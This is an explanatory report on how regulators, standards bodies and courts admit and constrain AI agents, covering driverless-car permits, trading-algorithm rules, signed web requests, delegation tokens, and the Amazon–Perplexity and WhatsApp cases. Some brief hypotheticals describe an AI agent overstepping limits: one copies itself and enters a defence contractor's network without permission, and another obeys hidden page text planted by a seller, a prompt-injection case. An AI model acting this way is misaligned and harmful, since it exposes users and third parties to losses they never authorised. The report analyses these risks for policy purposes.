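The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It normally had to give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, but *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42* required immediate suspension where public safety demanded it. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging, which they saw only ten days later. Cruise insisted that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to play the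 full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a bad connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report with the federal road-safety agency, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

The suspension took effect at once, but it came 22 days after the accident, partly because officials depended on the company to tell them what had happened. The 2026 rules give officials more information and more ways to respond. Companies must report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can declare a closed area, after which the company has two minutes to direct its cars out. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or area without suspending it, which is useful because a regulator that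 can only impose a complete ban may hesitate to do so.

### How safe the admitted cars are

The best crash data are for Waymo, the largest robotaxi company. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its cars' crash record over 56.7 million driverless miles with an estimate for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

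The researchers work for Waymo, but they published their methods and the paper was peer-reviewed. The comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the study doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person. The study also covers too few miles to compare death rates. At the US average of about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than the drivers they replace. It is not evidence about Zoox or Nuro, whose cars run different software.

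Unlike human drivers, a fleet of self-driving cars can also fail all at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city and blocked traffic, and the company paused its service.

### Could the same design admit general-purpose agents?

The rules for exchanges and for California's roads both require a responsible company, access that widens in steps, continuous monitoring and a quick way to stop the machine. Much of this would work for Tally, the bill-collecting agent from the first section. The hospital would be responsible for it. Tally could start by drafting reminders for staff to approve, then send them itself for small debts, and only later negotiate repayments. The hospital could cap how much debt Tally may write off and how many messages it may send in an hour.

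Numerical limits are less effective for an agent than for a trading algorithm. A computer can check an order's price and quantity before the order goes out, but counting letters can't distinguish a harmless one from one that sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong insurer. The hospital would do better to restrict what Tally can reach, by keeping diagnoses out of the files it can read and allowing it to write only to addresses already on record.

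Evidence from one task also doesn't transfer well to another. Thousands of polite reminders are little evidence of how Tally would handle a dispute, just as driving on dry streets is little evidence of how a car would handle snow. California approves a self-driving car only for stated conditions, and an operator could likewise approve an agent for one task at a time. This sacrifices some of the appeal of a general-purpose agent, which is worthwhile where mistakes would hurt other people but excessive for an agent that only arranges its owner's meetings.

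Frequent updates cause more trouble. Suppose the hospital wants 3,000 clean tasks at each of two stages, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%. At 100 tasks a day, Tally needs 60 days to complete both stages. If the supplier replaces the underlying model every two months, Tally will have to start over just as it finishes. Fifty hospitals that pooled their results could complete the same number of tasks in little more than a day, but they would all have to run the same version and be willing to report their failures to one another.

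California requires new evidence when a company makes any of seven listed changes, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation, according to Inside Global Tech. ESMA instead expects firms to test again after any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour. It lists retraining as an example and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one. ESMA's approach suits AI agents better, because a fixed list is likely to miss some of the ways a model can change. But a hospital can follow this approach only if it knows when the model has changed, so it would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

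Even then, testing will often lag behind the model, which makes limits outside the model more valuable. Knight's $2 million limit didn't work, but enforcing it would have required no knowledge of the trading code. An operator can likewise cap an agent's spending or deny it permission to delete records without knowing anything about the model's latest update.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. Knight's attempted repair spread the fault, and Cruise's car injured the pedestrian further by following its routine for getting out of the way. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. An agent stopped halfway through a transfer between two accounts could leave the money missing from both, so its operator should test the shutdown as thoroughly as the task. Shutting an agent down also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending a letter.

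The requirement for a responsible company may be the hardest to copy for AI agents. An exchange deals with a limited number of licensed firms, while a website may receive an agent from anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and may not be able to tell whose agent it is. Companies could act as brokers for agents by vouching for them, imposing their own limits and paying for any damage, but they would charge fees and might refuse unpopular customers. Brokers make sense for payment systems and electricity grids, where one participant can harm thousands of others, but not for reading public web pages.

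### Financial regulators on AI agents

Financial regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to agents built on language models. The definition of algorithmic trading in ESMA's briefing would cover many of these agents, though the briefing does not discuss them specifically. RTS 6 applies if an agent chooses an order's price, size or timing, even when a person approves the order before it goes out. It does not apply if the agent only points out an opportunity and a trader composes the order. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains solely responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

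Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary, says that ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they set their limits. The EU AI Act does not currently treat AI trading as high-risk.

ESMA also says that trading algorithms should be explainable, but the rule it derives this from is much weaker. That rule requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate. A firm can know in general how a language model works and still have no reliable account of why the model sold a particular share. The model will give a reason when asked, but that reason may not be what caused the sale. If supervisors required a true explanation for each decision, they would probably keep language models out of algorithmic trading.

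In the United States, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take so many steps that a firm can't reconstruct what happened. It suggested that firms consider restricting agents' access to systems, recording their actions and deciding where a person must step in. These measures are not conditions of entry, but brokers must still apply the ordinary limits to any order an agent sends.

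The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that if many firms rely on similar models, the models might all sell at the same moment. Limits on individual firms don't prevent this, because every order could be within its firm's limits. The Bank also warned that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. As a partial defence, exchanges can halt trading in a share whose price moves too far. Operators of other shared systems who expect many copies of the same model to arrive together would need something similar, such as a cap on the total traffic from all agents.

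## How does an AI agent prove what it is and whom it acts for?

When an AI agent visits a website, the site's operator may want to know which software it is, who runs it, which user authorised it, and whether it is safe. Identity schemes can establish at most the first three. When Tally, the bill-collecting agent, visits an insurer's website, a digital signature can link it to the firm that sells it, and a token can show that the hospital gave it permission. Neither shows whether Tally will send a patient's records to the wrong person.

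Even the software is hard to identify. Developers publish "model cards" that describe a model's training and test results. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes. The paper adds that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

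### A signed web request, step by step

Most software that visits websites identifies itself with a User-Agent string, a line of text such as "ExampleBot/2.0" that it sends with each request. Anyone can put any name in it, so sites also rely on IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. But agents in rented data centres often share addresses or change them. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that blocking a shared address can shut out innocent users, and that an agent that moves to a new address loses any reputation it had built up.

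Web Bot Auth is a proposal to replace an agent's self-declared name with a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Suppose Porter, a shopping agent whose operator controls the web address porter.example, tries to visit a shoe shop's website.

1. Porter's operator creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard location on porter.example.
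2. Before Porter requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request. These include the shop's address, the address that leads to the public key, and the signature's start and expiry times.
3. The shop's server fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature. The check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and nobody has altered the signed parts.
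4. The shop applies its own policy. It might admit Porter, limit it to a hundred requests a minute or block it.

An impostor can put Porter's name in a User-Agent string but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The shop will still recognise Porter after the operator replaces its keys, because the lasting identifier is the web address.

The check proves that someone who holds a key published at porter.example signed the request. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, say the check does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the subject. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, puts authenticating users and assigning reputations to agents outside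 the group's scope.

A dishonest operator can abandon a blocked address and register another. Signatures are therefore much better for admitting agents a site already trusts than for keeping out those it doesn't.

A signature also protects only the parts of a request that it covers. If Porter signs the shop's address but not the particular page, anyone who intercepts the signature can reuse it anywhere on the shop's site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and the signature in its worked example lasts about three hours. The protocol does not require an agent to sign the contents of an order, so an operator that wants to protect a purchase from tampering has to add that protection itself.

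*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish a card stating an agent's purpose and expected request rate. Both would be the operator's own claims. A site could compare the stated rate with the actual one, but the purpose would be much harder to check.

### Permission from the user

The simplest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the password, but then the agent can do everything the account holder can. A delegation token is safer, because it lets the agent do only certain things for a limited time. The insurer could, for example, issue a token that lets Tally read the payment status of the hospital's bills for one hour. A thief who copied the token could not use it to change the hospital's bank details, and could not use it at all after the hour was up.

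Agents can also pass work to other agents. If Porter asks a second agent to compare prices, Porter should pass on permission to read prices but not to spend money. Otsuka and colleagues use "scope attenuation" to mean that each handover may narrow the permission but never widen it. They find that OAuth 2.0, the most common standard for tokens that carry these permissions, works well for one handover, but that no deployed standard lets a shop verify a longer chain of handovers.

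According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, and 45.6% run agents on shared keys. If five agents share a key, the insurer can't tell from its records which of them read a file, and cancelling the key stops all five.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement from a third party that its holder can show to others. A testing laboratory could sign a statement that version 3 of Porter had passed a security test, and the shop could check the signature without contacting the laboratory. This is the closest an identity scheme comes to showing whether an agent is safe. The shop would still have to trust the laboratory's test, and would need a way to check that the agent on its website was version 3.

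Payment networks have begun to combine these methods. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025 and built on Web Bot Auth, approved agents sign their requests and indicate whether they are browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register and gives them a token to use instead of the customer's card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses verifiable credentials called mandates, in which the user approves either a particular basket of goods or limits within which the agent may shop.

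### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Priya tells Porter to buy her running shoes for no more than $120 by Friday. Suppose the shop accepts signed requests and mandates, and her bank accepts payment tokens.

| Step | What the evidence proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Priya approves the limits on her phone, which signs a mandate | Someone who could unlock her phone agreed to them | Whether Porter understood which shoes she wanted |
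| Porter sends the shop a signed request | The sender held a key published at porter.example | Who owns Porter, and whether Priya sent it |
| The shop signs a basket containing one pair at $110 | The shop offered those shoes at that price | Whether they are any good |
| The shop compares the basket with the mandate | The order is within Priya's limits | Whether Porter chose well |
| The bank checks the payment token and approves the charge | The token is valid and the account can pay | Whether Priya will want a refund |

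Suppose another seller has hidden text on its page instructing AI agents to buy its poor-quality shoes for $119, and Porter obeys. Every check still succeeds, because Porter is the agent it claims to be and the price is within the limit Priya approved.

The mandate does cap Priya's loss at $120. If Porter had spent $300, the signed limit would also show that she never agreed to it, and the shop would have to explain why it accepted the order.

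### Why agents are hard to count

Porter's operator might run one model with three sets of instructions, for shoes, groceries and flights, in 10,000 conversations at once. That could be one agent, three or 10,000, depending on whether one counts models, sets of instructions or conversations. The operator can also replace the model, or the software and tools around it, and still call the result Porter.

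How to count AI agents depends on the purpose. Someone recalling a faulty model needs to find every product that uses it, while a limit on traffic works better if it counts all of an operator's agents together. If a shop allowed each agent a hundred requests a minute, an operator could start 50 copies and send 5,000. Web Bot Auth makes this harder by treating every request signed under one web address as coming from the same source, although an operator could still buy 50 addresses. Where each participant gets a vote, running copies could also give one operator many votes.

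Counting AI agents to assign liability is harder still. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Those agents no longer exist, and no company accepts that the agent that approved the connection was its own.

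Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that courts can penalize the one that caused the harm. They think penalties on humans won't be enough, because agents make many decisions that nobody reviews. A fine could deter an agent that needs money for its goals, but only if that agent is the one fined.

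### Registering a responsible owner

Their solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Each action on its behalf would need a digital certificate. The human owner would first give a certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant narrower permissions to other AI systems, much as Porter lets its price-comparison agent read but not spend.

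The law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, which would provide thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through self-interest. AI managers need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste resources and go out of business. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent aims and take care to avoid fines.

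The case for thin identity is much stronger than the case for thick identity. A bank could refuse to lend to an agent without a certificate that can be traced to an owner. Thick identity depends on AI systems having goals that last long enough for them to guard an A-corp's money. Otsuka and colleagues observe that agents often lose their working context between tasks, and an agent like that would have little reason to protect next year's budget.

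An A-corp with few assets would also be judgment-proof, like the firm in Shavell's example, so fines would do little to deter it. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This helps, but requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital would be more reliable.

Certificates are also more useful for contracts than for preventing or investigating break-ins, because a shop can ask for one before it accepts an order, but an agent can connect to a badly protected network without showing one. If companies that rent out computing power dealt only with certified customers, investigators might trace the agent through whoever paid to run it. Tracing it would be harder if it ran on an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

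In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) instead propose registering an AI system as a legal object linked to one or more identified people or companies. They argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their plan would serve much of the purpose of thin identity without creating a new kind of corporation, and lawmakers could adopt it without deciding whether fines deter software.

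Registering every agent would be excessive. Kevin Werbach, who teaches at the Wharton School, has proposed tiered registration, which could keep the burden in proportion to the risk. A simple version might exempt agents that only read public pages, require a named owner for those that spend money, and require insurance for those that could cause large losses. A new tool can move an agent up a tier, so the tier would have to depend on the agent's current permissions rather than on how its operator described it at registration.

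### Anonymity, small developers and stolen keys

At a working-group meeting in November 2025 (minutes in IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor described a program that Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, might use to check what prices a shop shows anonymous visitors. If the program has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Another participant, Eric Rescorla, wanted to protect anonymous browsing and suggested focusing on programs that overload websites.

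Rescorla and Barnes (2026) have since proposed an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. An organisation called an anchor checks an agent's operator and issues an endorsement. The agent then shows a website that it has a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. The site learns which anchor vouched for the agent but not which agent it is. The site can still limit each agent's requests, because an agent can use its endorsement there only once in a given period, to obtain a credential that allows a fixed number of requests.

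The Consumer Reports program could then prove that it was a legitimate agent without revealing its name, although a shop could still show every endorsed agent false prices. But sites could no longer block a particular agent or audit its behaviour over time. How well limits on requests worked would also depend on the cost of registering. If each endorsement allowed 1,000 requests a day, an operator sending a million a day would pay $100,000 at $100 per endorsement, but only $1,000 at $1.

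Anonymous schemes still give anchors power over agents, because an anchor can refuse to endorse one. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that many sites might rely on a small number of anchors, which is convenient for operators but would make a refusal very damaging. They also note that a large company that delivers web pages for many sites could act as an anchor. Anyone who runs an official registry of agents would have similar power and should have to publish their criteria, give reasons for a refusal and allow appeals.

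Small developers could gain or lose from signed requests. Keys are cheap, and Nottingham expects small operators to benefit because they would no longer need their own IP addresses. But if sites admit only agents they have heard of, a newcomer will struggle to build a reputation. Gillmor worried that the result would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". At the same meeting, Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about an agent's identity or only about its behaviour. She thought identity was a poor proxy for behaviour. Her point is persuasive for public pages, where a site can slow down any visitor that makes too many requests, but weaker for payments, where a shop may need to find someone responsible after the agent has gone.

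Stolen keys are a more practical worry. A thief who copies Porter's private key can sign requests as Porter, and the protocol has no way to revoke the key immediately. The operator can remove the public key from its website, but a shop may keep using a saved copy. The sample key directory in Meunier and Major's draft lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, long enough for the thief to send 144,000 requests at a hundred a minute. The key alone wouldn't let the thief spend Priya's money, because a payment also needs her mandate.

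### Standards and adoption in 2026

The IETF approved the working group's charter in October 2025 and planned to have specifications ready for final approval by April 2026. In September the main protocol was still at its first working-group draft. The group also had not settled the argument over anonymity. The agenda for its July meeting allotted 40 minutes each to signed requests and the anonymous alternative (IETF, 2026).

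Other standards bodies are at an early stage too. In April, a credentials group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) heard a proposal for recording agents' identities and permissions, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026). In the United States, CAISI began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Otsuka and colleagues report that a separate US government paper on agent identity names five areas for work but gives no guidance on implementing them.

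Some companies already use signatures, although the standard is unfinished. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and the blog guide *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, checks such signatures in its firewall. Most web requests still carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a machine or has something to hide. Operators can also choose not to identify their agents, as Perplexity did when its shopping agent visited Amazon.

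## Who may refuse an AI agent entry to a website or platform?

A website's owner can block any agent it can recognise. Courts and regulators get involved if an agent gets in anyway and the owner wants it stopped, as in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. They also get involved if the owner shuts an agent out and the agent's developer complains, as several developers did when Meta closed WhatsApp to rival AI assistants.

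### The robots.txt convention

Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to tell programs which pages to stay out of. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the convention in 1994, and the IETF published a formal version in 2022. The file is meant for crawlers, which follow links from page to page and copy what they find, usually for a search engine or to train an AI model. The owner puts it at a standard address on the site and can set different rules for different crawlers.

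Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Under the IETF's specification, its rules are not a form of access authorisation, and a crawler that never reads the file can still fetch every page listed in it. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a publisher's claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring the file, which he compared to a "keep off the grass" sign.

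The convention suits crawlers fairly well, because a search company wants to stay on good terms with millions of sites and can easily check one small file before it starts. It works poorly for an agent that logs in for a user, because the file can list pages but not conditions. An insurer could use it to ask Tally, the bill-collecting agent, to stay out of its billing pages, but not to admit Tally only when a hospital had given permission.

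It is unclear whether an AI agent acting for a user should obey a site's robots.txt file. Ordinary browsers have never checked it, and according to Google's documentation, the company's tools that fetch a page at a user's request generally ignore it. Ignoring the file is reasonable when a program opens one page for one person, but harder to defend when an agent opens 500 pages to answer a single question, because that puts about as much load on the site as a crawler would.

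### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser fetches Amazon's pages throughout.

Amazon had objected to this kind of shopping before Comet existed. According to Amazon's account in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Perplexity agreed to a pause in 2024 but later resumed with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon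 sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent.

Amazon said Perplexity's shopping agent was a security risk to customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both may be right, since a company can have a security concern and also profit from acting on it.

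On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures had used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission, but the court held that it broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Chesney read that decision to mean that a customer's consent could not override Amazon's refusal.

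The injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit suspended it on 17 March while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

### Why the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Chesney based the decision mainly on authorisation. The Ninth Circuit did not address that issue in its decision of 4 August, because the judges thought Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

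The court reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's own because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's system. Nor could the Assistant be the one that entered, because the law applies to whoever accesses a computer, and the court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left the user as the one who accessed Amazon's system. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

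The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and if the Assistant's visits were illegal, the customers who requested them might also have committed crimes. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because much of it concerned the chance that the Assistant would miss the best product or price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

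EFF, which filed a brief in the case, says the result is legally and technically right because users operate the tool. It is hard to see a customer's order for a kettle as breaking into a computer. But the ruling depends heavily on whose computer makes the connection, which matters little to a shop. Some agents run in a browser on their developer's servers. Such an agent could send Amazon the same requests and place the same orders as Comet, but its developer would face a much greater risk of liability. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, concludes that developers should avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit.

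### The claims that remain

The court ruled on whether Amazon was likely to win, based on an early record, and stressed that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

A footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon can therefore close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden agent, or sue the customer for breach of contract. It has little reason to sue customers over small purchases, and it could sue Perplexity for breach only if a contract binds Perplexity. Contract claims can succeed, though. Ropes & Gray note that hiQ Labs, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won its CFAA argument at the Ninth Circuit but lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment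 against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

Amazon could also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with another's movable property. California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer system or impair its working. A single purchase by an agent does not meet that test, but it might be met if many agents together slowed the site down.

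Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman notes that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped brokers grab tickets. He asks whether this means Amazon should win on other legal theories. He also sees a danger in relying on contracts, because people could face serious legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking whether they had permission. But he doubts that the law should ignore an owner's clear objection, and thinks there may be no easy answer.

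Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had failed to respect Chesney's findings of fact and that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). A software trade association supported Amazon, saying the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September.

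Amazon then amended its lawsuit. It alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

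The surviving claims are still only allegations, but they bear on the weak points of the August ruling. The argument that a tool cannot access a computer would not protect an employee who entered Amazon's site, because an employee is a person. And if the phone version reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers, the most important fact in the appeals court's reasoning would not apply to it.

### An agent that chooses its own shop

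Comet's users don't direct every click, so the August ruling already covers an agent that works out the steps for itself. But in that case the user chose to shop at Amazon. Suppose instead that Priya tells Porter, the shopping agent, to buy running shoes by Friday, and overnight Porter opens an account at a shop she has never heard of.

Porter cannot have accessed the shop's computers in the legal sense, because it is a tool. It is doubtful that Priya accessed them either, since the CFAA, the US anti-hacking law, requires intentional access and she had no particular shop in mind. Porter's operator designed how it finds shops but didn't choose this one. A court might decide that Priya or the operator intended the visit in a general sense, or that nobody did, in which case the CFAA would not apply.

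ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a different degree of developer control would change the result. Developer control is separate from the agent's autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. When an agent picks shops by searching the web for the lowest price, its developer has little say over where it goes. If the developer tells it to prefer shops that pay commission, the agent may need just as little direction from Priya, but the developer has a much larger part in choosing the site.

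A more useful test would be who could have stopped the visit after the shop objected. Priya may never learn of the objection, but Porter's operator can add the shop to a list of places Porter must avoid. It would make sense to hold the operator responsible once it has received clear notice, at least for accounts and payments. But any shop could then override its customers' choice of software by sending a letter, which the Ninth Circuit was reluctant to let Amazon do.

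### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival assistants

Businesses can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. The API was built for customer service, but developers also used it to let people chat with AI assistants. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 50 million people who used ChatGPT this way.

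On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp, which it owns. When the ban took effect in January 2026, Meta AI was the only such assistant left there. The European Commission had opened an antitrust investigation in December, and in February it warned Meta that it might intervene before the investigation ended. On 4 March Meta let rivals back in for a fee.

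The Commission provisionally concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Teresa Ribera, its head of competition policy, said competitors could not afford it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*. For example, if an assistant's provider had to pay 5 cents per reply, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the provider €30 a month, more than many people pay for a chatbot subscription. One test of such a fee is whether Meta AI could survive if it had to pay the same amount.

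On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that applied before 15 October, including free access. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties, if it disobeys. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

### Dominance and refusal of access

The June order was an interim measure, which the Commission can impose if a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* notes that the Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

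A company is dominant if it can act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. European law permits dominance but forbids abusing it. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) states that Meta has apparently been dominant in consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023. People join WhatsApp because their friends already use it, so a rival app can't easily attract them by being slightly better.

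Even a dominant company can usually choose its business partners. The law firm Steptoe explains that a first refusal to supply a competitor is generally an abuse only if the competitor cannot do without what it asked for. Abuse is easier to establish when a company withdraws access it had already granted, especially to something it had voluntarily opened to others. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025, when it ruled against Google for keeping another company's electric-car charging app off Android Auto.

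This distinction could decide the case. ChatGPT has its own app and website, so OpenAI can reach people without WhatsApp. The 50 million users are evidence that the channel was useful, but don't establish that it was indispensable. A small assistant such as Poke, one of the complainants, may depend on it much more. Treating withdrawal of access more severely than an initial refusal may discourage platforms from ever opening up. But outside developers are unlikely to build on a platform that can remove them as soon as it launches a competing product.

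### Meta's defence and the proceedings elsewhere

Meta argued that the assistants put technical pressure on its systems, that they didn't need WhatsApp, and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published in October (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

Technical pressure is a reasonable concern, since a chatbot conversation can run to far more messages than a question about a parcel, but Meta could have limited the number of messages for every heavy user of the interface. The ban instead depended on the kind of product a company offered, so it would have excluded an assistant with a hundred users even though a retailer with a million was allowed. Days before the Commission's order, Meta had also launched an AI agent that answers customers for businesses on WhatsApp.

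*EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (Irish Times, 2026) quotes Meta's complaint that OpenAI and other giants would get for free a service that European companies pay for. The complaint has some merit, since WhatsApp costs money to run and OpenAI can afford to contribute. It supports charging a cost-based fee to everyone whose use adds to those costs, but not a fee that only rival assistants have to pay.

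Italy's competition authority acted earlier. It was already examining how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp when the new policy appeared. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how the authority widened that investigation to cover the ban and imposed interim measures of its own. Kirkwood reports that Italy and Brazil both obtained exemptions, so people there could keep using other chatbots. If WhatsApp kept working normally in those two countries, that would count against Meta's argument about its systems, although worldwide access would create a larger load.

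Meta said it would challenge the Commission's order in the EU's General Court. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order, but the court can. Steptoe notes that in 2001 the court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within months, because the legal basis was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. No ruling on Meta's challenge had emerged by early December 2026. The Commission still has to meet the full standard of proof in its main investigation.

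### Trespass and abuse of market power

Computer-access law concerns whether a visitor entered without permission, and the owner's motive is mostly irrelevant. Competition law starts from the owner's market power and the effect of the refusal. Neither the Amazon ruling nor the WhatsApp order gives agents a general right of entry. Amazon may still use its own software to try to block Comet, and a European website with many competitors may refuse all agents without giving a reason.

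The table shows how four kinds of refusal would probably fare under European competition law if the owner were dominant.

| Refusal | Probable position of a dominant owner |
|---|---|
| The same limit on all automated traffic | Safe, if the limit also binds the owner's agent in practice |
| A block on agents that hide their identity | Defensible, if the owner admits agents that identify themselves and behave well |
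| A ban on all agents, including the owner's | Harder to attack, because the owner isn't favouring its own product |
| A ban on every agent but the owner's | At serious risk, especially if rivals previously had access |

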